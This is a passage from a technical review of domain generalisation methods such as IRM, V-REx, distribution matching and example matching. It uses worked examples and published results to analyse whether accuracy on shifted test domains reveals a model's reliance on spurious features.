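IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's on the source domains and 49.8 points higher in the test domain. Kamath and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured IRM, because its hyperparameters were chosen to maximise the lowest accuracy across all three domains, including the test domain, while ERM's were arbitrary. They repeated the experiment with squared loss and 100 random settings for each method. IRM still had clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the IRM run with the lowest training objective did notably worse on the test domain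 than a model that always outputs zero. So IRM can produce a model that mostly ignores colour, but someone with only the source data might well have picked a different one.

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on simulated regressions, where the true coefficients are known, so feature use need not be inferred from accuracy. With three source domains, IRM recovered the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM in every variant, and it put less weight on the non-causal inputs. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), however, IRM did no better than ERM on a different coloured version of MNIST under either of two ways of dividing the data into domains, although a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

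### Penalising unequal losses

V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), compares only the size of the loss in each domain:

$$\min_f \ \sum_d R_d(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}_d\big(R_d(f)\big).$$

As $\beta$ grows, the losses must become equal. The method is motivated by a form of worst-case training. Ordinary robust training protects against mixtures of the source domains, in which every domain has a positive weight. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains that REx also allows negative weights, which represent shifts more extreme than any difference seen among the sources. The variance penalty is a smoother version of this idea.

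In the two-number data, choosing the model with equal losses in both sources selects the right feature, shape. The shape-only model has a loss of 0.375 in both sources, whereas the colour-only model with outputs of ±0.7 has losses of 0.185 and 0.325. Choosing by equal losses works here because shape is equally noisy in every source.

When the noise in the stable relationship varies between domains, the V-REx penalty can favour the spurious feature. In the earlier regression example, predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20 in the two domains, because the noise in $Y$ differs. Using its effect $X_2$ as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both, and no other weighting of the two features makes the errors equal. V-REx therefore prefers $X_2$ to the causal predictor at every value of $\beta$, although an outside influence could set $X_2$ to a million. The ideal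 IRM constraint rejects this predictor, because its coefficient is not the best one in either domain.

The paper that introduced REx argued that equalising losses protects against changes in the distribution of inputs where IRM can fail. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) objected that the method lacked a theoretical justification and proposed penalising the square root of the variance instead. That change would not help in the regression example, because the errors of $X_2$ have no variance.

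Large networks cause another problem for IRMv1 and V-REx because they can memorise their training data. The loss then goes to zero in every source domain, and so do the gradients that IRMv1 penalises and the variance that V-REx penalises. Mahajan and colleagues observed this on rotated digits, where training with plain ERM lowered the IRM penalty as the training error went to zero. In such cases, a low penalty on the training examples gives no information about which features the network uses.

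### Matching distributions

Other methods penalise differences in the distribution of the representation:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \ \sum_d R_d(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \mathrm{Dist}\big(P_d(\Phi(x)),\, P_{d'}(\Phi(x))\big).$$

Matching methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the feature distributions of different domains. CORAL compares the covariances of the features, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares the averages of many functions of the features. Adversarial methods such as DANN train a second network to predict the domain from the features, and train the representation to make those predictions inaccurate.

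None of these distances involves the label. In the two-number data, half the images in each source are red and half are green, so colour has the same distribution in both and incurs no penalty. But a feature that detects cows perfectly would incur a penalty if cows were more common in one source country than in the other.

The usual remedy is to match distributions separately within each class, so that images of cows in one domain are compared with images of cows in another. In Colored MNIST, this penalises colour, because colour matches the label on 90% of images in one source domain and 80% in the other, but it does not penalise shape. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. It would fail if the mix of digits within a class changed between domains.

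Mahajan and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. The label depends only on a hidden stable quantity $x_c$ and is positive when $x_c \geq 0$. The model sees $x_1 = x_c + \alpha_d$ and $x_2 = \alpha_d$, where $\alpha_d$ is a domain-dependent offset. Within each class, $x_c$ is uniform over the ranges below.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset $\alpha_d$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
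| $x_c$, positive class | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_c$, negative class | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| $x_1$, positive class | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_1$, negative class | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |
| Accuracy of "positive if $x_1 \geq 1.5$" | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The changes in the offset and in $x_c$ cancel, so $x_1$ has the same distribution within each class in both sources. It satisfies the class-conditional condition exactly, and a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the classes, makes no errors. The target has no offset. Every negative example there is still below the threshold, but so are three quarters of the positives, so accuracy is 25% on the positive class and 62.5% overall if the classes are equally common. Any threshold between 1 and 2 makes no errors on the sources, but the best of these reaches only 75% overall accuracy on the target.

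Subtracting the two inputs gives $x_1 - x_2 = x_c$, which is 100% accurate in all three domains. But within the positive class, $x_c$ ranges from 1 to 3 in one source domain and from 0 to 2 in the other, so the penalty applies to the correct representation but not to the wrong one.

IRM's ideal constraint would not have prevented the mistake either. In both source domains, the label is always positive when $x_1$ is between 2 and 4 and always negative when it is between −1 and 1. By the definition given earlier, $x_1$ is therefore stable across the source domains and becomes unstable only when the target domain is included.

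Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional matching yields a representation that generalises if the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. That condition roughly holds in the slab data, but their networks trained with class-conditional matching still relied on the spurious linear feature. The researchers suggest that a network can shift this feature's distributions until they match across domains, which would let it satisfy the matching objective.

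### Matching pairs of examples

Three methods compare individual examples instead of whole distributions. All of them minimise

$$\sum_d L_d\big(h(\Phi(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_{(j,k)} \mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j),\,\Phi(x_k)\big),$$

where $L_d$ is the classification loss, $h$ is the part of the network after the representation, and each pair $(j,k)$ comes from two different domains. The methods differ in how they choose the pairs.

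Random-Match pairs any two examples of the same class. In the two-number data, such a pair differs in colour 26% of the time and in shape 37.5% of the time, because shape is the noisier cue. The penalty is therefore larger for shape than for colour, and the source loss already favours colour.

Perfect-Match pairs examples of the same underlying object, such as one handwritten digit coloured once by each domain's rule. The two copies always share a shape but differ in colour 26% of the time, so the method penalises only the use of colour.

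The advantage of matching depends on what varies within a pair. Researchers can make pairs by augmentation, such as rotating or flipping a photograph, but a rotated picture of a cow on grass still contains grass, so the pair discourages reliance on orientation but not on the background. Mahajan and colleagues' guarantee for Perfect-Match therefore assumes that every feature caused by the domain can vary between images of the same object. They also prove that the data cannot identify the causal features, even when it records which images show the same object, so matching can rule out some representations without showing that the remaining ones are causal.

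MatchDG is for datasets where nobody knows the true pairs. It starts with random same-class pairs and learns a representation in which the members of a pair are close together and examples of other classes are far away. For a pair $(j,k)$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,k)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,k)/\tau} + \sum_{i:\,y_i\neq y_j} e^{\mathrm{sim}(j,i)/\tau}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two representations and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. Every few passes through the data, the algorithm replaces each pair with the nearest same-class example from another domain. Once this settles, a second phase trains the classifier with the pairs found.

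The procedure assumes that two examples of the same class have more similar causal features than two examples of different classes. But if a spurious feature dominates the early representation, the nearest neighbours may be images with similar backgrounds. The search did better on rotated digits, where the true partner was among the ten nearest candidates for 64% of inputs, compared with 49% for an ERM representation. All three methods have the practical advantage of comparing representations rather than losses, so the penalty does not disappear when the training error reaches zero.

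### Splitting the weights

CSD, short for common-specific decomposition, works on the classifier's weights. As Mahajan and colleagues describe it in their paper on privacy, the method separates a part with the same weights in every domain from a part whose weights vary, and uses only the common part for prediction. A simple form for a linear final layer is

$$w_d = w_c + \gamma_d\, w_s,$$

with the common weights $w_c$ perpendicular to the domain-specific direction $w_s$.

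If a logistic classifier were fitted separately to each source of the two-number data, shape would get a weight of 1.10 in both, while colour would get 2.20 in the first and 1.39 in the second. Averaging the two classifiers leaves colour with a weight of 1.79, more than shape. But the classifiers differ only in the colour direction, so their common part perpendicular to that direction has a weight of 1.10 for shape and zero for colour, which removes even the colour weight that both sources share.

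The split is less clean if shape's reliability also varies, because the difference between the classifiers then mixes shape and colour, and the common part keeps some colour. With only two source domains, the classifiers differ along a single direction, so a spurious feature outside that direction stays in the common part.

### Too few domains and nonlinear models

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that IRM can also rely on spurious features. In their model, each label produces some stable features and $d_e$ spurious ones, all with Gaussian noise, and the average of the spurious features changes between domains. They assume unlimited data from each of $E$ source domains. If everything is linear and $E > d_e$, the ideal IRM solution uses only stable features, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \leq d_e$ and the domains' averages are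 linearly independent, the ideal solution relies on spurious features.

IRM can use spurious features when a combination of them has a stable relation to the label across the sources. Suppose two spurious features have noise of variance 1, and their averages are $(y, 3y)$ in one source and $(3y, y)$ in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has an average of $4y$ and a variance of 2 in both sources, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. The sign of the sum gives the correct label 99.8% of the time, compared with 84% for a stable feature with average $y$ and variance 1. In a new domain with averages $(y, -3y)$, the sign of the sum is right only 8% of the time. Adding that domain to the sources would have ruled out the sum.

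Colored MNIST has a single spurious feature, which helps explain why two source domains can be enough there. Real photographs probably contain far more spurious features than there are domains available for training. Adding domains helps only if the spurious correlations vary among them.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor by drawing a ball around each source domain's average in the space of spurious features. The predictor uses stable features inside the balls and is the ERM predictor everywhere else. When there are many spurious features, nearly all the source data fall inside the balls, so the IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small. A test domain whose average is moderately far away falls almost entirely outside the balls, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, accuracy can be close to zero.

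The proof shows that the penalised objective permits such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one. The construction is contrived enough that a trained network might never resemble it. Still, the result removes IRM's guarantee on targets unlike the sources, where it is most needed. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar results for several alternatives, including the variance penalties.

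### The gap between IRM's ideal and its penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which occurs even with unlimited data and any number of source domains. They changed the two-number data so that shape is wrong on 10% of images in every domain, while colour is wrong on 20% in one source and 25% in the other. They calculated the solutions of ERM, ideal IRM and the relaxed version of IRM that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows. The outputs below are for images whose shape indicates label 1.

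| Model | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Loss, source 1 | Loss, source 2 | Loss, colour wrong on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The ideal solution ignores colour, but the relaxed one depends on it even more than ERM does. The relaxed penalty only tests whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would lower the loss, so errors can cancel. In the first source, the correct outputs are 0.946 when colour agrees and 0.385 when it disagrees. The relaxed model's outputs are slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second, and the two errors contribute equal and opposite amounts to the gradient. They cancel however often colour is wrong. Adding more sources in which colour is wrong on less than 28% of images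 does not change the solution.

Accuracy would not reveal any of this. All three models give a positive output whenever shape indicates 1, so all three are 90% accurate in every domain, including one where colour is completely reversed. The extreme target separated models well by accuracy in the original Colored MNIST, but here colour affects only the models' confidence, so they differ in loss but not in accuracy.

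The effect was weaker in trained networks. With the original architecture, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss on this problem. IRMv1 was more clearly worse only when the network processed shape and colour separately.

Limited data makes it harder to choose the penalty strength. Kamath and colleagues took three sources from which relaxed IRM learns the shape-only predictor, then changed the error rates by half a percentage point or less, as sampling might. After the change, the only solution left was to output zero for every image. A penalty that is too weak leaves the predictor using colour, but one that is too strong can stop it using shape too, and in 2021 there was no principled way to choose the strength.

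Even the ideal version of IRM can select the wrong model when there are two stable features. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, both features have a fixed relation to the label, but one is uninformative more often in some domains than in others, so its accuracy varies. If that feature is often informative in the source domains, IRM chooses it, although the other has a lower worst-case loss over all domains.

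### When the stable features are already there

Later work on ERM suggested that it is often unnecessary to change what a network learns, as the methods so far try to do. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson kept the representation of an ERM network and refitted only its final layer, using a small set of data in which the spurious correlation did not hold. This removed much of the reliance on the spurious feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that ERM representations often contain the stable features in usable form.

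The two-number data shows how much the final layer can matter. A logistic final layer trained on the pooled sources of the standard setting gives shape a weight of 1.10 and colour a weight of 1.73, so the model follows colour whenever the two disagree and is 10% accurate in the reversed domain. Refitting those two weights on images with random colours leaves shape at 1.10 and reduces colour to zero. This raises accuracy in the reversed domain to 75% without changing the representation.

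A low score on a shifted target therefore reflects what the whole model relies on, and the underlying representation may be better than the score suggests. The repair needs either extra data from a setting where the correlation breaks down or labels for the spurious feature to balance the source data. It also cannot recover a feature that the network never learned, and simplicity bias would predict that the network never learns the slab.

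### More spurious features and higher accuracy

Averaging models can raise accuracy on a shifted target without making the features more stable. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two models that classify camels, cows and dogs. One uses the animal's shape and background, and the other uses its shape and fur. Given an image of a dog with brown fur standing on grass, the first model gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because grass suggests a cow. The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because brown fur suggests a camel. Both predictions are wrong, but the averaged scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly predict a dog.

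The combined model uses two spurious features instead of one, and benefits because they point to different wrong answers. Lin and colleagues work this out for three classes. In one example, each of two models uses two stable features and three spurious ones, with no overlap. On the target, each spurious feature keeps its usual link to a class with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a value typical of a randomly chosen class. A single model fails when all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class. The combined model fails only when at least five of the six do. Ignoring negligible noise terms, the accuracies are

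$$1 - \frac{p^3}{9} \quad \text{for each model, and} \quad 1 - \frac{2p^5}{81} - \frac{17p^6}{729} \quad \text{for their average.}$$

At $p=0.9$, accuracy is 91.9% for each model and 97.3% for the average. In both cases, three fifths of the features in use are spurious (three of five in each model and six of ten in the average). The gain from averaging depends on the spurious features failing independently. If a target made them all point to the same wrong class, they would outvote the stable features, and both the individual models and the average would score close to zero.

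To test the idea, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a ten-class dataset whose images each have 32 coloured patches that act as separate spurious features. At $p=0.7$, two networks differing only in their starting values scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their averaged outputs scored 78.6%. At $p=0.9$, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the averaged outputs scored 29.3%. When the data had only one spurious feature, both networks learned it and averaging helped very little.

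Lin and colleagues also studied CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with captions. WiSE-FT, an existing method, averages CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. BANG is Lin and colleagues' refinement of WiSE-FT. The target datasets include ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs similar to ImageNet's, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions.

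| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 73.1% | 79.7% | 64.9% |

The ranking of the first two rows reverses between targets, much as the ranking of the ideal models did on either side of the crossover. Fine-tuning raises accuracy by 9 points on photographs like those in ImageNet and lowers it by 12 on renditions. The older methods had to extract stable features from a few source domains. CLIP's pretraining already provides features from a much broader collection of data, so the choice becomes how much of them to keep during fine-tuning.

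WiSE-FT was right on many images that both of its component models got wrong, as we would expect from the camel and cow example. Visualisations also suggested that the averaged model used a wider range of features. BANG improved on WiSE-FT by making the fine-tuned model less overconfident before averaging, so that its mistakes did not outweigh the other model's answers. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the fine-tuned model had been 37% accurate with an average confidence above 70%.

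These datasets have no labels showing which features are spurious. WiSE-FT's gain of 4.9 points over the original CLIP could come from better use of stable features, a wider spread of spurious ones, or both, and the accuracies do not show how much each contributed.

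## Experiments that measure accuracy and feature use together

To find out whether target accuracy tracks feature use, researchers need to measure both on the same models. Most researchers who have done this added the spurious feature to the data themselves.

### Slab networks on a near and a far target

In their paper on privacy, Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on the two slab sources and tested them on the near target ($p=0.2$) and the far one ($p=0.9$), where $p$ is the share of examples whose linear feature is uninformative. They call these values "slab noise" in one passage, although the noise that varies is in the linear feature. Each network had one layer of 100 ReLU units followed by two linear layers. They compared ERM, IRM and the matching methods with a stable-only reference model, trained with the linear feature fixed at a constant.

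The researchers measured feature use with the linear-randomised AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the randomised version, they replaced each example's linear value with one drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of label, and left the slab value unchanged. This AUC drops to 0.5 if the model relies entirely on the linear feature and stays the same as the ordinary AUC if the model ignores it.

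For the ideal models described earlier, the measure is 0.5 for the linear-only model and 0.9 for the slab-only model. The combined model, which uses the slab only when the linear feature is uninformative, scores $0.5 + 0.4p^2$ if the resampled values come from the target. This gives 0.52 on the near target and 0.82 on the far one, although it is the most accurate possible model on both. A low value therefore shows that a model uses the linear feature, but not that doing so will reduce its accuracy. A network that has learned nothing also scores 0.5, so the measure should be read together with accuracy.

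On the near target, ERM and Random-Match had good accuracy and low linear-randomised AUCs, and ERM was more accurate than the stable-only reference model. Anyone choosing between ERM and the reference model by accuracy would have picked ERM, which relied on the spurious feature. On the far target, only the models that used the slab had good accuracy.

Mahajan and colleagues plotted these results without printing the values. Their causal-matching paper does list accuracies for a fully randomised target, which one can use to estimate the results at other strengths of shift.

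### How much of the slab the networks learned

For that experiment, Mahajan and colleagues used the same sources and a target with $p=1$. They trained each method with ten random seeds and tuned it on source data only. The last column and the rows for ideal models in the table below are new calculations, explained after the table.

| Method | Source, $p=0$ | Source, $p=0.1$ | Target, $p=1$ | Target accuracy implied by the second source |
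|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0% | 96.0% | 57.6% | 60% |
| DANN | 99.9% | 94.8% | 53.0% | 48% |
| MMD | 99.9% | 95.9% | 62.9% | 59% |
| CORAL | 99.9% | 96.0% | 63.1% | 60% |
| Random-Match | 100.0% | 96.1% | 59.5% | 61% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 99.9% | 96.0% | 55.9% | 60% |
| Class-conditional MMD | 99.9% | 96.0% | 58.9% | 60% |
| Class-conditional CORAL | 99.9% | 96.0% | 64.7% | 60% |
| Perfect-Match | 99.9% | 97.8% | 77.8% | 78% |
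| Ideal linear-only | 100% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Ideal slab-only | 90% | 90% | 90% | – |
| Ideal combined | 100% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

Perfect-Match's 20-point lead over ERM is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the researchers paired examples by the slab they lay in, which gave the method information about which values of the stable feature belonged together. No real application would have this information.

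Even so, Perfect-Match did not produce a slab-only model. It scored 99.9% on the first source, where a slab-only model would score 90%. It must have used the linear feature when that feature was informative and the slab, imperfectly, when it was not. The network with the best accuracy on the fully randomised target was therefore an incomplete version of the combined model.

Results on the second source support this reading. The linear feature is informative for 90% of the examples in that source, and all nine methods were almost perfect when it was informative. Their accuracy on the source should therefore be $90\% + 10\% \times a$, where $a$ is their accuracy on the remaining examples. The linear feature is uninformative for every target example, so target accuracy should equal $a$. The prediction is within about five points for every method and within a quarter of a point for Perfect-Match.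 Testing on the most extreme target possible therefore measured something already visible in a tenth of one source, although only because an uninformative linear value is recognisable in these data.

The same reasoning gives the accuracy at any other strength of shift as $(1-p) + pa$, using the measured target accuracy for $a$:

| Model | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.4$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
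| ERM | 91.5% | 83.0% | 61.8% | 57.6% |
| Perfect-Match | 95.6% | 91.1% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Ideal slab-only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These estimates match the order that Mahajan and colleagues reported on the near target, with ERM slightly more accurate than the stable-only model. ERM had learned to use the slab feature only enough to move the crossover from $p=0.2$ to about 0.24.

They also qualify the conclusion that accuracy reflects stable features only under extreme shift. Mahajan and colleagues tested only two strengths of shift, one close to the sources and one close to complete randomisation. By this estimate, ERM would already be seven points behind the slab-only model at $p=0.4$, a gap of more than four standard errors with 1,000 test points per model. Perfect-Match would stay ahead of the slab-only model until $p=0.45$, and ahead of ERM at every $p$ above zero. The shift needed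 to rank two models by their use of the slab therefore depends on the pair, and a moderate shift is enough for some pairs.

In the slab experiments, Mahajan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy from training data to target tracked feature use, which made it more informative than target accuracy itself. Estimated accuracy on the near target is about 6.5 points below average source accuracy for ERM and about 3.3 points below for Perfect-Match, while an ideal slab-only model loses nothing.

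### Rotated digits and mean rank

Photographs and handwritten digits have no single number that researchers can resample. For rotated digits, Mahajan and colleagues instead used known matches between domains, since each domain contains the same handwritten images at a different angle. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on angles from 15° to 75° and tested it on 0° and 90°, with 2,000 images per domain.

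The mean rank measures how similarly a network represents the same digit at different angles. For each image, candidate images from another domain are sorted by their distance from it in the network's representation, and the mean rank is the average position of the true partner. A lower value means the representations are more similar. In the causal-matching paper, the mean rank was 27.4 for an ERM representation and 18.6 for a MatchDG representation.

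Perfect-Match had the highest target accuracy and the lowest mean rank. Random-Match was more accurate on the target than ERM and IRM, but had a higher (worse) mean rank than either. Mahajan and colleagues took this as evidence that a method can generalise better without learning more of the stable features.

The training objective is another possible explanation. Random-Match pulls together the representations of any two images of the same class, so a 7 with a crossbar and a 7 without one should end up with similar representations. This helps the classifier because new angles are less likely to move an image across a class boundary. But it also removes the differences between individual 7s, which the mean rank depends on. If a network represented every 7 identically, the true partner would be no closer than any other 7. With about 200 examples of each digit per domain, the mean rank would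 then be about 100, even though the network would still represent the digit's class, which is all that the label requires.

The mean rank therefore depends on how much individual detail a network keeps as well as on how little the angle affects it. Perfect-Match has an advantage on this measure almost by construction, because its penalty is the distance between true partners. The mean rank also depends on the number of candidates, so its values are comparable between methods on one dataset but not across datasets.

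The accuracy differences were small where there were many source domains. The causal-matching paper gives these target accuracies for the same test angles:

| Source angles | ERM | IRM | Random-Match | CSD | MatchDG | Perfect-Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five angles | 93.0% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Digits, three angles | 76.2% | 75.7% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
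| Digits, two angles | 59.7% | 59.5% | 63.8% | 62.0% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Clothing, five angles | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 81.6% |

With five source angles, Random-Match beat ERM by only 0.4 points on digits and trailed it on images of clothing. The rotated digits also have no spurious feature in the sense used so far, because every digit appears at every angle and the angle therefore does not predict the label. A network that fails at 90° may simply not recognise sideways digits. Accuracy and mean rank can disagree on the rotated digits, but this experiment doesn't test whether a model can be accurate while relying on a shortcut.

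### Coloured digits with the colours permuted

Another experiment in the privacy paper does test this. Mahajan and colleagues coloured about 70% of the rotated digits, using colours correlated with the label. They tested each network on two versions of the digits at unseen angles. In the ordinary target, the colours followed the training pattern. In the other, they randomly changed each coloured image to a different colour.

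| Method | Training data | Ordinary target | Target with colours permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.7% | 95.2% | 25.3% |
| IRM | 99.7% | 95.4% | 25.4% |
| MatchDG | 99.4% | 95.5% | 25.5% |
| Random-Match | 99.8% | 96.8% | 28.9% |
| CSD | 99.9% | 96.6% | 42.9% |
| Perfect-Match | 97.8% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table, including 94.9% for Perfect-Match on the permuted target, but the pattern is the same. On the ordinary target, the accuracies of all six methods are within 1.6 points of each other. Someone choosing by that accuracy would pick Random-Match over Perfect-Match, even though Random-Match loses 68 points when the colours change and Perfect-Match loses about two.

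The ordinary target domain contained angles that the networks had never seen, but colour predicted the label in the same way as in training. Accuracy there therefore could not reveal whether the networks used colour. Even a large shift can leave the spurious feature unchanged, so an unfamiliar domain does not necessarily test for a shortcut.

The figures also suggest that three of the networks relied almost entirely on colour when it was present. If each digit has its own colour and a network classifies every coloured image by colour alone, it gets all the coloured images right on the ordinary target, which gives it 70 points, and all of them wrong on the permuted one. Its score on the uncoloured images is the same on both targets, so the two accuracies should differ by exactly 70 points. The differences are 69.9 for ERM and 70.0 for both IRM and MatchDG. This would also explain why each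 of these methods has the same standard deviation on both targets. The networks would have classified only about 84% of the uncoloured digits correctly (25.3 of 30 points), a weakness that the coloured images hid on the ordinary target.

Perfect-Match probably avoided the shortcut because the shortcut varied within some of its pairs, as in the two-number data. If the two copies of a digit were coloured independently, 42% of the pairs contained one coloured and one uncoloured copy. MatchDG had to find its own pairs, and the search evidently did not remove the correlation between colour and class.

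### Several changes at once

In chest X-rays, the spurious feature changes along with everything else that differs between hospitals. Mahajan and colleagues used three public collections of X-rays, two as sources and one as the target, and created a shortcut by shifting every image without pneumonia downwards in the sources only. With the RSNA collection as the target, ERM scored about 80% and 82% on the sources and 55.1% on the target.

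The best method differed among the three target collections, although the shortcut disappeared in the same way in each. A hybrid of MatchDG and augmented pairs was best on RSNA, with 64.3%, and on NIH, with 57.6%. On CheXpert it scored 60.6%, behind CSD at 64.4% and IRM at 63.3%. The researchers could not measure feature use on these images, so they could not tell whether CSD relied less on the vertical position or was less affected by some other difference between the collections. They suggested that the natural variability of the images might explain why the ranking changed.

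### Hospital records with an added shortcut

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, controlled the strength of a shortcut in real records from 30,680 intensive-care patients. Their models used data from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They trained the models on data from three regions of the United States and tested them on data from the South.

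Results on the unaltered data could not distinguish the methods. ERM reached an AUC of 0.879 in the South, no worse than the 0.852 of a model trained on the South's own records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not out of distribution. In this setting, stronger penalties for differences between regions lowered the AUC on the target.

They then added one feature to every record, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. In the South, they flipped 90% of the values, so the feature usually pointed to the wrong outcome. In the source regions, they varied the average flip rate and kept the regions' rates ten percentage points apart, so an average of 10% meant rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. The table gives AUCs in the South for models they selected on source data.

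| Average flip rate in the sources | ERM | Best of seven other methods | Model trained on the South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.963 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.963 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.963 |

The domain generalisation methods clearly beat ERM only in the first row, where the shortcut was strongest. Even there, the best of them, at 0.400, ranked patients worse than chance and far worse than ERM did without the added feature. In the last row, the feature was useless on average across the sources, so ERM was unlikely to rely on it and the other methods could gain little by avoiding it. The middle column also slightly overstates how well the alternatives performed, because it takes the best of seven results in each row.

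The last column shows that accuracy can mislead about which features a model uses. The model trained on the South had by far the highest AUC, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as completely reliant on the spurious correlation. That is slightly overstated, because the added feature alone would give an AUC of 0.90 in the South, so a model at 0.963 must also have used the patients' measurements. But the model had learned that the feature points to the opposite outcome, so it would perform poorly in a region where the feature was usually right. It would still be the best choice for a hospital in the South treating its own patients, as long as the relationship held.

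In another test, Zhang and colleagues made gender the shortcut by dropping some patients. In the Midwest, for example, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women died, while in the South, the target region, the figures were 10% and 50%. When they gave the models gender as an input, the correlation between each model's predictions and gender rose, and ERM's AUC in the South fell from 0.766 to 0.652. Greater use of the shortcut went with lower accuracy when the relationship between gender and death was reversed in the target.

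They repeated the test on pneumonia X-rays, with a target collection in which men and women had pneumonia equally often. Giving ERM the patient's gender changed its AUC from 0.640 to 0.669, a difference within the variation between runs. Relying on a shortcut lowers accuracy less when the target randomises it, as here, than when the target reverses it.

Zhang and colleagues caution that the shortcuts in their experiments were simple and extreme, often a single variable that the model had to avoid. They suspect that real spurious correlations are subtler and harder to isolate, which may be why the methods that helped against these shortcuts did not consistently help on unaltered medical images.

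### Causal features in natural data

Researchers can fix feature use before training by choosing the inputs, instead of measuring it afterwards. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they picked out the features that causally influence the outcome and compared models restricted to those features with models that could use all of them.

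The unrestricted models were more accurate in every task, on both the training domain and new ones. Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy between domains. In the slab experiments, by contrast, the size of the drop identified the models that used the stable feature. Nastl and Hardt advise that anyone who wants accuracy in new domains might as well train the best possible model on all features.

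This result is a problem for choosing features by their causal role, but less so for choosing them by their stability. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) responds that many non-causal features in these datasets are stable, so a model that uses them gains accuracy in every domain. It adds that several of the causal features changed their relation to the outcome between domains, and that Nastl and Hardt did not check for this before including them. If so, the causal models did not use only stable features and cannot serve as a reference for models that do. The result then doesn't show whether the unrestricted models gained accuracy from stable features that the causal models lacked or from spurious ones that still worked in the new domains.

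### Question answering and the size of the shift

If accuracy becomes informative as the shift grows, accuracy on the most distant targets should best indicate which features a model uses. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), a study of CLIP, fits part of this pattern. It ordered 33 image datasets by how far out of distribution they were for CLIP. Different fine-tuning methods gave similar accuracy on the nearer datasets, but the paper's own method gave higher accuracy on the more distant ones. The study compared only accuracies, so it doesn't show whether the more accurate models used more stable features.

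In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a given text. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other question-answering datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question or choosing an answer of a typical length.

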